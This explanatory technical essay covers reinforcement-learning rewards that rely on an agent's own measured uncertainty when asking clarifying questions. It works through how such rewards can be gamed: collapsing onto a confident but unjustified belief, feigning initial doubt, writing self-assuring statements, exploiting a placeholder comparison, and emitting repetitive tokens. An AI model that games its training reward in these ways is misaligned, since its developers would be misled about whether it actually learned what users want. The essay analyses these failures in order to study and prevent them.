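# How rewards based on an agent's own measured uncertainty are gamed by overconfidence and leading questions

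## How an agent is rewarded for reducing its own uncertainty

Language-model agents are programs that carry out tasks by writing messages and calling tools such as search engines or booking systems. People rarely tell an agent everything it needs to know, so a useful agent has to notice what is missing and ask for it. Developers often train this skill by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Since 2025, several research groups have added a reward for asking good questions, which the model earns when a question and its reply reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. Many of these groups measure that uncertainty with the same model they are training, so the model can earn the reward either by finding out what the user wants or by becoming more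 certain without finding out.

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "book me a flight next week" as an example of a request that no agent can act on until it has asked about dates, airport and budget. Suppose the airport and budget are clear and four flights remain, all equally likely to be the one the user wants: Monday morning, Monday evening, Thursday morning and Thursday evening. The flight the user wants is the true intent. The policy, which is the model being trained, doesn't have access to the true intent, but the training system often does because whoever built the task wrote it down.

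The simplest reward is 1 for booking the right flight and 0 for anything else. If the policy asks for the day, then for the time of day, and books correctly, it scores 1. It also scores 1 if it asks whether the user likes window seats and then picks the right flight at random, which happens one time in four. If it asks both useful questions but garbles the date in the booking call, it scores 0. The reward can therefore favor an irrelevant question over two useful ones. Averaging over enough attempts would correct this, but it takes a great many attempts when a long conversation gets only a single number at the end.

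### Group-relative training

The problem is sharper under the training method that most of this work uses. Group-relative training, of which GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is the best-known version, samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with each other. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

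Training then raises the probability of every token the policy wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a penalty keeps the policy near a reference model. If one attempt in five books the right flight, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. If all five fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A policy that guesses among four flights without asking fails all five attempts in about 24% of groups.

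The problem is worse on real tasks. Early in training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Kong and colleagues found that outcomes did not vary within 31% of groups on a collaborative programming benchmark, 38% on a suite of interactive tasks, and 76% on τ²-Bench, a set of long customer-service tasks with tools.

Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the scale of the reward. A group whose rewards differ only in the second decimal place produces advantages as large as those of a group whose rewards differ by whole points, so a tiny spurious difference between attempts can cause a full-sized update when nothing else separates them.

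### Belief, entropy and information gain

To give a question its own reward, the training system needs a number for what the question achieved. The usual starting point is a belief: a probability distribution over the possible intents, given the conversation so far. Before any question, the belief puts 1/4 on each flight. Entropy measures how spread out a belief $b$ is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_y b(y)\,\log_2 b(y)$$

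For the four equally likely flights, the entropy is 4 × (1/4) × 2 = 2 bits. The policy asks "Monday or Thursday?" and the user replies "Monday", which leaves two flights with probability 1/2 each and an entropy of 1 bit. The information gain is the reduction in entropy, here 1 bit, and it would have been the same if the user had replied "Thursday". Asking about the time of day removes the other bit, leaving all the probability on one flight and an entropy of zero.

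Other questions gain less on average. "Is it the Monday morning flight?" gains the full 2 bits if the reply is yes, but that happens only a quarter of the time. A no leaves three flights, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty, for a gain of 0.42. The average is 0.81 bits, less than the 1 bit from the even split. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that uses this calculation. A language model proposes yes-or-no questions, sorts the remaining possibilities into those that would produce a yes and those that would produce a no, and favours the question with the most even split. The score was used only to choose among questions. The model's weights were not updated, so the score could not change the model that computed it.

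The average over replies is the expected information gain of a question. Write $Y$ for the intent, $R$ for the reply and $q$ for the question. The expected gain is then the mutual information between intent and reply:

$$I(Y;R \mid q) = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(Y \mid r, q)\big] = H(R \mid q) - H(R \mid Y, q)$$

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, state the first version as the ideal objective for a model that asks clarifying questions. The second version, which is often easier to reason with, takes how unpredictable the reply is and subtracts how unpredictable it would be to someone who already knew the intent. If the user always names the right day, the subtracted term is zero and the day question is worth 1 bit. If the user names the wrong day one time in ten, the question is worth 0.53 bits. The reply about window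 seats may be quite unpredictable, but knowing the flight would not help anyone predict it, so the two terms are equal and the question is worth nothing.

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule computes its new belief as

$$b'(y) = \frac{p(r \mid y, q)\,b(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(r \mid y', q)\,b(y')}$$

The right-hand side contains only the prior belief, the question, and the answerer's habits of reply, so a preference for being certain cannot affect the result. If the user errs one time in ten and replies "Monday", the two Monday flights go to 0.45 each and the two Thursday flights to 0.05 each. An agent that reported 0.9 for Monday morning would have made a mistake. An agent that updates this way can raise its expected gain only by choosing a better question, which is the behaviour developers hope to train. It cannot expect to become more confident in a particular flight, because its belief in Monday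 morning after the question, averaged over the possible replies, equals its belief before.

Under Bayes' rule, the expected gain is never negative, but the gain from a single reply can be. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) attributes negative gains to language models being imperfect updaters that misleading text can confuse. That is one cause, but even a perfect updater can have negative gains. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the Monday morning flight and 0.1 to each of three others, which gives an entropy of 1.36 bits. If the user truthfully rules out Monday morning, the three remaining flights are equally likely and entropy rises to 1.58 bits, even though the agent has learned something important.

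Language models aren't guaranteed to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their probabilities come from their weights, which training changes. Training can therefore cause belief collapse, in which a model's belief concentrates on one intent without evidence to justify it.

### Policy, answerer and belief estimator

This kind of training involves three roles. The policy decides whether to ask, what to ask and when to act. The answerer replies, and in training it is almost always a simulated user, a second language model whose instructions contain the true intent. The belief estimator is the model or procedure that computes the belief in the reward formula.

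A reward is self-measured when the policy and the belief estimator share weights. Deng and colleagues, for example, train a small model to ask clarifying questions on behalf of a tool-using agent, and use the same model to score how likely the user's goal has become after each reply. They note that any sufficiently capable model could do the scoring, but they use the policy because it is supposed to reduce its own uncertainty. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, keep the roles separate, with a Qwen2.5 policy, a fixed GPT-4o as the user, and a frozen reference (a copy of a model that training never updates) as the belief estimator. They object to self-measurement because the reward drifts as the policy changes.

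Implementations of self-measured rewards commonly block gradients from flowing through the reward. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes the gain as a "stop-gradient quantity", and Deng and colleagues also detach gradients when they compute the reward. The update then treats the reward as a fixed number, so training cannot raise it by the most direct route, differentiating through the belief calculation. This precaution is easy to overrate because it leaves at least two other routes to inflated beliefs. Every update still changes the shared weights, so the next batch of rewards comes from a different belief estimator. A policy can also shift the measurement by what it writes, if the conversation used to measure the belief includes the policy's own text.

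### Three ways to write the reward

The most literal version of the reward is the entropy drop:

$$r_t = H(b_{t-1}) - H(b_t)$$

Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning*, used it to train Nous, an agent that questions a user about a scientific diagram before anyone draws it. They describe a diagram by attributes such as layout, colour palette and number of components, and take the starting probabilities for each attribute from a corpus of existing diagrams. When a reply settles an attribute, that attribute's entropy falls to zero, and the reward is the total entropy removed. In the flight example, day and time of day are two attributes worth 1 bit each, so the reply "Monday" earns 1 bit. Nous's beliefs are stored in a table of probabilities outside the policy. Training the policy cannot change this table, so the reward is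 not self-measured.

The reward becomes self-measured when the probabilities come from the policy. Hu and colleagues define such an estimator for their search agent InfoReasoner, computed from the policy's own sampled answers, though they train on a different quantity. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) includes a similar reward among its options, equal to the maximum possible entropy minus the current entropy of a prediction about the user's type. With four types, this reward ranges from 0 bits when the prediction gives them equal probability to 2 bits when it is certain of one. Neither formula contains the true intent, so certainty about the wrong flight scores the same as certainty about the right one.

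The rise in log-probability of the true intent $y^*$ does contain it:

$$r_t = \log b_t(y^*) - \log b_{t-1}(y^*)$$

If the user wants Monday morning, the reply "Monday" raises the agent's probability for that flight from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit, the same as the entropy drop. For a Bayesian belief, both quantities average out to the mutual information between intent and reply. They differ when the belief is wrong. An agent that moves its weight onto Thursday evening gets a positive entropy drop but a negative score on this measure.

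*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced IGPO, the best-known self-measured version of this reward, for agents that answer questions by searching the web. After each search, the training system adds to the transcript a stock sentence saying there is now enough information to answer, followed by the correct answer, and measures the probability the policy assigns to each token of that answer. The average log probability represents the policy's belief in the correct answer at that turn, and the reward is the increase in this average since the previous turn. The final turn instead gets an ordinary reward for word overlap with the correct answer. IGPO normalises the two kinds of reward separately within a group of 16 attempts, then credits each turn with its own reward plus those of all later turns.

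On seven question-answering datasets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 60.2, against 51.9 with GRPO and outcome rewards alone. A 3-billion-parameter model, which more often fails every attempt in a group, went from 32.3 to 48.9. With the information-gain reward alone, the larger model still reached 53.5. Wang and colleagues read this as showing that the reward is not open to hacking. The result is decent evidence that a reward whose formula includes the correct answer resists hacking, but little evidence that a reward based on the drop in entropy does.

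Their failure analysis includes a training question that asks who wrote *Childhood*. The dataset's answer is Leo Tolstoy, but the agent found Nathalie Sarraute's book of the same title and received a reward of −0.81 for that turn. Several people have written a book called *Childhood*, and the agent would have to ask the user which one they meant, because a web search can't reveal it. Deng and colleagues apply the same form of reward to hidden intents like this one, with the user's goal in place of the correct answer. Their trained questioner raised average task success from 15.4% to 17.8% on 165 held-out customer-service tasks, a modest gain on a small test.

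InfoPO, the method of Kong and colleagues, needs neither a list of intents nor the true one. It rewards a turn for the action shift that its reply causes. After the policy takes its next action $a_{t+1}$, the training system scores that same action twice, once with the reply in the history and once with a placeholder where the reply was:

$$r_t = \log \pi(a_{t+1} \mid \text{history, reply}) - \log \pi(a_{t+1} \mid \text{history, placeholder})$$

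If the policy responds to "Monday" by searching for Monday departures, and gives that search a probability of 0.8 with the reply and 0.2 without it, the reward is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. The policy's probabilities over its own next action stand in for an explicit belief about flights, so the reward is still self-measured. In an idealised form, this reward averages to the mutual information between the reply and the next action, while the other two rewards average to the mutual information between the reply and the user's intent. These quantities can differ because a reply can change what an agent does next without revealing anything about what the user wants.

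| Method | Reward | Source of replies in training | Belief estimator | Self-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous (Sun and colleagues) | entropy drop | simulated user | table of attribute probabilities | no |
| IGPO (Wang and colleagues) | rise in log-probability of the true answer | web search | the policy | yes |
| Clarifier (Deng and colleagues) | rise in log-probability of the true goal | simulated user | the policy | yes |
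| InfoPO (Kong and colleagues) | action shift | simulated user or task environment | the policy's next-action probabilities | yes |
| CIGAsk (Li and colleagues) | rise in log-probability of the true answer | simulated user | frozen reference | no |

### Why developers let the policy measure itself

This kind of reward is appealing partly because it can take less computation than the standard way to credit intermediate steps, which is to train a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come from a given point. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) write in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* that training a critic often takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. Their method, Delta-Belief-RL, instead uses the policy's own belief in the right answer. Wang and colleagues score all the turns of an attempt in a single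 pass through the model, and report that their optimised calculation adds less than 0.02% to the time of a training step. InfoPO takes about 1.6 times the usual training time on average, but it also uses conversations the system has already collected and needs no further exchanges with the user.

The reward also arrives turn by turn. In the flight example, the question about the day earns its bit even if the booking call later fails, while the question about window seats earns nothing even if the guess turns out to be right. Groups in which every attempt fails are no longer wasted, because some of their questions are still better than others. InfoPO, by Kong and colleagues, uses this by giving the information reward more weight when outcomes within a group are nearly identical and less when they differ more.

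Auzina and colleagues argue that a question's usefulness depends on the beliefs of the agent asking it, since the same question can help one agent and give another no new information. Suppose the policy has learned in training that this airline's Monday flights are always full. Asking about the day would then be pointless, and the gain measured from the policy's own beliefs would be zero. An outside estimator without that knowledge would still credit the question with 1 bit, so training would keep rewarding the policy for asking it.

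Only this last consideration requires shared weights. Li and colleagues also do without a critic and give credit turn by turn, but they use a frozen copy of the policy as the estimator. A frozen copy doesn't match the policy's current knowledge, and the mismatch widens as the policy learns during training.

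## How overconfidence raises the measured reward

Suppose the policy asks whether the user likes window seats, and the user says yes. A Bayesian belief would stay at 1/4 for each of the four flights, but a language model's belief can move anyway. Say it moves to 0.97 for Monday morning and 0.01 for each of the other flights. The entropy of the new belief is

$$0.97\log_2\frac{1}{0.97} + 3\times 0.01\log_2\frac{1}{0.01} \approx 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 \text{ bits}$$

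Measured entropy has fallen from 2 bits to 0.24, so a reward equal to the drop gives the policy 1.76 bits, more than the 1 bit it would earn by asking about the day and updating correctly. Even a less extreme shift would earn more than 1 bit if the policy put a probability above about 0.81 on one flight and split the rest equally among the other three.

The policy is no better at booking than before. If each of the four flights is still equally likely to be the right one, Monday morning is right one time in four. The log-probability of the true flight rises by 1.96 bits when Monday morning is right and falls by 4.64 bits when it isn't, so the expected change is about −3 bits.

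| Question and update | Belief afterwards | Entropy drop | Expected change in log-probability of the truth | Chance of booking correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, Bayesian update | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 bit | +1 bit | 1/2 |
| Window seats, Bayesian update | 0.25 each | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Window seats, belief collapse | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.76 bits | −2.99 bits | 1/4 |

Hu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the entropy drop, which is why they train InfoReasoner on the log-probability of the correct answer instead.

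The example uses an invented belief to show that collapse would earn a high reward. It doesn't establish that training would lead to collapse, which depends on when the system measures the belief and how an update can change it.

### Inflated starting uncertainty

Over a conversation of $T$ turns, the entropy drops add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[H(b_{t-1}) - H(b_t)\big] = H(b_0) - H(b_T)$$

because every intermediate entropy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Hu and colleagues count this as a merit, since rewarding each step then amounts to rewarding the overall reduction in uncertainty. But the cancellation is plain algebra and holds for any sequence of beliefs, justified or not. Only the first and last measurements affect the total.

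An honest policy that asks about the day and then the time of day earns 2 bits in total, while the collapse earns 1.76 bits with only one question. If the reward subtracts more than 0.24 bits per question, the collapse scores higher. Developers do add such penalties; the reward used by Auzina and colleagues includes one on the number of turns. A more extreme collapse, to a probability of 0.999, earns 1.99 bits, so a much smaller penalty is enough to put it ahead.

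The policy can also raise its reward, less obviously, by appearing more uncertain at the start. Suppose the user's request mentions an early start to the week, and an honest reading gives the Monday morning flight a probability of 0.7 and the other three flights 0.1 each. The starting entropy is 1.36 bits, so a question that identifies the right flight earns 1.36 bits. If the policy first writes "this could be any of the four flights", and the system measures the belief after that sentence, the starting entropy may be 2 bits. The same question then earns 0.64 bits more because the policy pretended not to understand the request.

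Inflating uncertainty and then lowering it raises the reward only under two conditions. The system must take its first measurement after the policy has written something, and the tokens that inflated the uncertainty must share the credit for the later drop. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first condition. Its method, SIOP, trains search agents without known answers and takes its first measurement from the user's query alone, before the agent has written anything.

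Feigning doubt in the middle of a conversation normally gains nothing, because the policy loses as much when entropy rises as it gains when entropy falls again. Clipping negative rewards to zero removes the loss, so the policy keeps the gain. Auzina and colleagues clip their reward for belief in the true answer this way, to avoid punishing temporary losses of confidence. Under their rule, a policy earns 1 bit when its belief in the true answer falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and returns to 0.5, and it can earn another bit by repeating this.

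Both exploits are theoretical, and the training results from Auzina and colleagues show no sign that their agent learned to oscillate. Clipping produced the most stable training of the variants they tried, and repeated questions became rarer as training went on. Their reward also penalised redundancy, which would make oscillating harder.

### How training can change the belief

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $\tau$ for a conversation and $r_\theta(\tau)$ for its self-measured reward. The reward has a subscript because it depends on the same weights as the policy. Training aims to raise the average reward over conversations the policy produces, and the gradient of that average has two parts:

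$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\theta(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The first part makes high-scoring text more likely. The second changes the measurement itself, leaving the text as it is.

The second part is dangerous on its own, and it is all that remains when a developer uses entropy directly as a loss. A model turns a numerical score for each option into a probability, and one step of entropy minimisation changes the score of option $k$ in proportion to

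$$b(k)\,\big[\log_2 b(k) + H(b)\big]$$

If all four flights have probability 1/4, this is zero for each and the scores don't change. If Monday morning has 0.28 and the others 0.24, the score for Monday morning rises by 0.045 units and each of the others falls by 0.015, so the next step starts from a larger lead. The formula doesn't include the user's replies, so a slight initial preference can grow into near-certainty without any conversation.

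Deng and colleagues remove this part by blocking gradients through the reward. *RLP* (2025) takes the same precaution when training a model to write a thought before predicting the next piece of ordinary text. The reward is how much the thought improves the prediction, and training applies gradients only to the thought's tokens.

#### Reinforcing what the model writes

The first part of the gradient can still raise the measured reward through the policy's own words. If the belief estimator takes the whole conversation as input, a sentence such as "the user clearly wants Monday morning" can push the belief towards Monday morning. Attempts that contain the sentence then score higher, and training makes the policy more likely to write it.

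Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, train text in a position to do this. Their agent works through material too long to fit in its context, so it keeps a written summary and rewrites it at every turn. After each rewrite, the training system asks the model what progress it has made and what information it still needs. It then averages the entropy of the model's next-token predictions over the answer. The reward for turn $k$ is

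$$R_k = \alpha\,\sigma(-\hat H_k) + r_{\text{final}}$$

where $\hat H_k$ is that average, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is a weight, and $r_{\text{final}}$ is the score for the final answer. Training reinforces the tokens of summaries that do well. In the flight example, a summary reading "Monday morning confirmed, only the booking remains" would probably make the model's answer more predictable than "day and time still unknown", whether or not the user had confirmed anything.

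Liu and colleagues include the final score, $r_{\text{final}}$, to keep the reward tied to success. This works as long as final scores vary within a group of attempts. When every attempt in a group gets the same final score, only the confidence term separates them, and it produces full-sized updates however small $\alpha$ is.

They also offer a theoretical argument that the measure tracks uncertainty about the true state of the task. They split the entropy of the answer into two terms, one of which is the information the answer carries about that state, given the summary and the question. But this term is zero, because the model writes the answer from the summary and the question alone, and once those are fixed, the answer cannot depend on the true state.

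Rewarding low entropy can help when the agent is also rewarded for outcomes. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent this way, and it scored 75.2 on inputs of 3.5 million tokens, against 71.9 for an agent trained on outcomes alone. Before training on the measure, they had found that larger falls in entropy went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of magnitude 0.68, and that choosing the lowest-entropy attempt out of five raised accuracy. However, the correlation comes from a model that had no incentive to lower its entropy without becoming more accurate.

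In one example from SIOP, most of the gain in measured probability came from the agent stating its answer, and very little came from the evidence for it. SIOP groups the final answers of several attempts by meaning and rewards each turn for raising the probability of the answer that attempt eventually gives. The question asked for the birthday of Zeinab Jammeh's husband. When a search returned the correct date, the measured probability of that date rose from 0.019 to 0.025, and the turn earned a reward of 0.20. When the agent then wrote the date as its answer, the probability rose to 0.810 and the reward was 2.79, including a separate bonus of 0.35 for the final answer. This is a single example, and the agent's answer was correct.

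He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when training keeps reinforcing the conclusions a model already prefers. They start with a reward of 1 for any attempt whose answer matches the most common answer in its group. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current policy, the best response to this reward changes the probability $p$ of the common answer to

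$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Suppose a policy names Monday morning in 40% of its attempts and each of three other flights in 20%. With $\beta = 1$, four full updates raise Monday morning's share from 40% to 64%, 83%, 93% and then 97%. Each other flight ends just under 1%, so the policy almost exactly matches the collapsed belief in the opening example. Real training takes smaller steps, and the calculation assumes that the most common answer stays the same throughout. He et al. extend the analysis to rewards based on a model's entropy and confidence, and find that these also sharpen the model's initial preferences.

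They conclude that sharpening helps if the model's initial favourite is usually correct. That is reasonable to hope for with a mathematics problem, which has one answer for everyone, but not with a hidden intent, which can differ between people who send the same request. If 40% of people who send this request want Monday morning, a belief of 0.4 is accurate, and a policy that sharpens it to 0.97 will be confidently wrong about the other 60%.

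Hu and colleagues recognise this danger in SIOP and multiply each answer's weight by a factor that grows with its support in the retrieved documents. At the correction strength they use, a less common answer can overtake a more common one only if its advantage in support exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. Support runs from 0 to 1, so the largest possible advantage is 1. They sample four attempts per question, and if three agree on a wrong answer, the fourth needs an advantage of more than $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so it cannot overtake the wrong answer however well the documents support it.

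#### Drift through shared weights

Training on the tasks can also change the belief, even if neither the reward formula nor the policy's statements about what the user wants contribute to the change. Suppose Monday morning is the right flight in many of the training tasks. Training raises the probability of booking it, and because the belief estimator shares the policy's weights, the measured belief in Monday morning may rise in other conversations too. A user's reply about window seats may then produce a larger drop in entropy than the same reply did before the update.

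Drift of this kind is hard to separate from real improvement. After training with the method of Auzina and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter agent's belief in the secret word in Twenty Questions rose faster from turn to turn than before. Its success rate went from 13% to 34%, so the agent had clearly improved. But the steeper rise could come from better questions, from a change in how the agent turns answers into beliefs, or from both. Scoring the same conversations with the old and new weights would help separate these causes. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent also improved, from 10% to 25%, with no visible change in its belief curve.

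### What group-relative training cancels

Group-relative training removes part of the incentive to become overconfident. Take five attempts at the flight task. Two ask about the day and earn 1 bit each. Three ask about window seats, and one of these collapses and earns 1.76 bits while the other two earn nothing. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.67, which gives the following advantages:

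| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Day question (two attempts) | 1 bit | +0.37 |
| Window seats, no collapse (two attempts) | 0 | −1.12 |
| Window seats, collapse | 1.76 bits | +1.50 |

If the weights drift so that every attempt measures 0.5 bits more than before, the mean also rises by 0.5 bits and the advantages stay the same. Doubling every reward also leaves them unchanged. A uniform rise in confidence therefore makes the reward curve look better, but training does not reinforce it. The same holds for the starting entropy when the system measures it on the shared prompt, because every attempt then starts from the same value.

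The difference between attempts remains, and in this group it is large enough to be harmful. The attempt that collapsed gets four times the advantage of those that asked a useful question, so training makes whatever it wrote that led to the collapse more likely.

The cancellation also requires every attempt to get a reply. If an overconfident model's measured uncertainty collapses after any reply, an attempt that asks about window seats earns 1.76 bits and one that books immediately earns nothing. Training then favours asking any question over asking none. If all attempts ask a question, the day question and the window-seat question both earn about 1.76 bits, so their rewards differ only by noise.

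Auzina et al. and Liu et al. compare attempts with each other at the same turn, so if measured uncertainty collapses after the first reply in every attempt, the effect cancels out. InfoPO instead pools all the turns in a group. If every attempt earned 1.76 bits on its first turn and nothing on its second, InfoPO would give each first turn an advantage of +1 and each second turn −1. All first questions would get the same boost, so none would be favoured on average, but individual updates would be noisier.

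### The placeholder gap in InfoPO

InfoPO has no explicit belief about flights to collapse, because it rewards the action shift that a reply causes. Its placeholder for the missing reply is the sentence "No information found." Write $h$ for the conversation before the reply, $o$ for the reply, $\varnothing$ for the placeholder, and $a$ for the next action, which consists of $L$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$. In full, the reward is

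$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\log\pi(y_k \mid h, o, y_{<k}) - \log\pi(y_k \mid h, \varnothing, y_{<k})\Big]$$

Overconfidence can raise this reward too. When the user names the wrong day one time in ten, the reply to the day question gives only 0.53 bits of information about the right day. But if the policy always searches for the day the user names, its next action depends completely on the reply, and the mutual information between reply and action is 1 bit. Following the reply may well be the best choice, but the reward measures how strongly the policy's action depends on the reply, which can exceed how much the policy has learned from it.

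Kong and colleagues present a theorem that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, given the conversation so far. Their proof uses a slightly different reward from the one above. It leaves out the division by $L$, and in place of the policy under the placeholder it uses the average policy

$$\bar\pi(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\pi(a \mid h, o)\big]$$

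which is how the policy would behave on average over the replies the user might give. The two are equal only if the policy reacts to "No information found." as it would to an average reply.

The difference is easy to derive. Leave length normalisation aside, and add and subtract $\log\bar\pi(a \mid h)$ inside the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a \mid h,o)}{\bar\pi(a \mid h)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\bar\pi(a \mid h)}{\pi(a \mid h,\varnothing)}\right]$$

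The first term is the mutual information $I(O;A \mid h)$. In the second, the reply no longer appears, and averaged over replies the next action follows $\bar\pi$. The term is therefore a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is never negative:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = I(O;A \mid h) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h,\varnothing)\big)$$

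The second term, the placeholder gap, grows when the policy behaves unusually under the placeholder, even if the reply has no effect on the policy's behavior. As with inflated starting uncertainty, the reward rises because the point of comparison has changed.

A sensible policy can have a large gap. Suppose that after any reply about window seats, the policy searches for flights with probability 0.9 and asks again with probability 0.1. These probabilities are the same whichever of these replies it gets, so the mutual information is zero. After "No information found.", it searches with probability 0.1 and asks again with probability 0.9. The gap and the reward are then both 2.54 bits.

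If the policy reacts to the placeholder the same way after a question about the day, that question has the same gap of 2.54 bits. It also has 0.90 bits of mutual information, because the policy searches for the day the user names. Its total reward of 3.44 bits is still the higher one, since a gap shared by every attempt cancels when the attempts are compared.

The policy can exploit the reward when what it writes changes the gap. Suppose it adds "I cannot continue until you answer" to the window-seat question. If this raises the probability of asking again after the placeholder to 0.99, the gap grows to 5.51 bits, and the irrelevant question scores higher than the useful one. The placeholder gap has no upper limit, whereas a reply with two possible values can contribute at most 1 bit of mutual information.

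The gap also weakens a second theorem in the same work, in which Kong and colleagues prove that a policy must accumulate a minimum amount of information reward to identify the user's intent reliably. With four equally likely flights and a success rate of at least 90%, the minimum is 1.37 bits. The minimum also holds for the reward used in training, which is in expectation at least as large as the reward in the theorem if length normalisation is again ignored. But the plain window-seat question earns 2.54 bits of the training reward while leaving the chance of success at one in four, so reaching the minimum does not show that the policy knows what the user wants.

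Dividing by the action's length in tokens, $L$, means the identity no longer holds exactly. It also favours short actions, because a shift of 2 bits becomes 0.5 bits per token in a four-token action and 0.05 in a forty-token one.

The placeholder gap was derived, not measured, and the published experiments test it only indirectly. Kong and colleagues compared four placeholders: the default sentence, "Empty observation.", random tokens, and repeated padding tokens. The average shifts were 0.207, 0.193, 0.220 and 0.205, with no statistically significant differences from the default. This is some evidence that the policy has not learned to misbehave under one particular sentence. The comparison does not measure the gap, because all four placeholders remove the reply and could share the same gap. Measuring it would require sampling several possible replies to each question and averaging the policy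 over them.

They also checked on τ²-Bench whether useless turns earn much reward. Actions they labelled good earned 0.380 on average, and those they labelled meaningless earned 0.017. If the gap were large on every turn, the meaningless actions should have earned more. However, the meaningless label covered mainly invalid, repeated or empty actions, and any message that was neither empty nor repeated counted as good. A fluent question about window seats would have counted as good, so the comparison is only weak evidence about how much reward irrelevant questions earn.

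Training on the information reward alone gave poor results. The 7-billion-parameter model's average across the benchmarks rose from 0.267 to 0.312, compared with 0.455 under the full method. A 4-billion-parameter model's average fell slightly, from 0.326 to 0.319. Performance also fell when Kong and colleagues kept the outcome reward but raised the weight on information from the usual 0.1 to 0.5 range to 2.0. They attribute that fall to the policy seeking too much feedback. A growing placeholder gap could also be a cause, but the experiments do not separate it from the mutual information.

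## What training on a model's own confidence has done in practice

Several research groups have trained models with confidence as the only reward. The model reads a complete problem, usually in mathematics, writes a solution, and gets a higher reward when its own probabilities are more concentrated. There is no user to question, so the model cannot raise its reward by finding out what someone wants. These experiments therefore isolate the effect of rewarding confidence on a model's beliefs.

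### Gains from rewarding low entropy

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with a method they call RENT. At each token of a solution the model has a probability distribution $p_t$ over what to write next. The reward is the average entropy of these distributions over the $T$ tokens, with a minus sign:

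$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark after group-relative training without correct answers. The five benchmarks were school word problems (GSM8K), three sets of competition mathematics (MATH500, AMC and AIME), and PhD-level science questions (GPQA). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME.

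A model can lose marks on these benchmarks by putting a correct answer in the wrong format, so Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained each model with a reward for formatting alone. With that reward, the same model scored 77.4% on MATH500 and 15.6% on AIME. RENT beat the formatting reward in 25 of the 30 combinations, so better formatting explains only some of the gain.

The set-up was favourable to RENT, though. On every benchmark except GSM8K, the models were tested on the same problems they had trained on. On GSM8K, which has separate training and test problems, Mistral-7B gained 11.1 points, but the other five models gained between 0.2 and 1.1. Some of those five had little room to improve, but the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, started at 74.5% and gained only 0.3 points, less than it gained from the formatting reward.

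### Entropy minimisation and self-certainty

All the RENT models had already learned to follow instructions. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried the entropy reward on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, which had not. The model often wrote repetitive gibberish before this training, and after a few updates it produced the same character for every prompt.

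A long run of one character is so predictable that its entropy per token is close to zero and its reward is close to the maximum. Because the reward averages entropy over tokens, even a small amount of repetition raises it. Take a ten-token answer with an entropy of 1 bit per token. If the model adds 90 repeated tokens at 0.01 bits each, the average falls from 1 bit to 0.11 without any improvement in the answer.

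Zhao and colleagues' own method, Intuitor, uses a different measure of confidence called self-certainty. It is the average divergence of the model's distribution from $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t)$$

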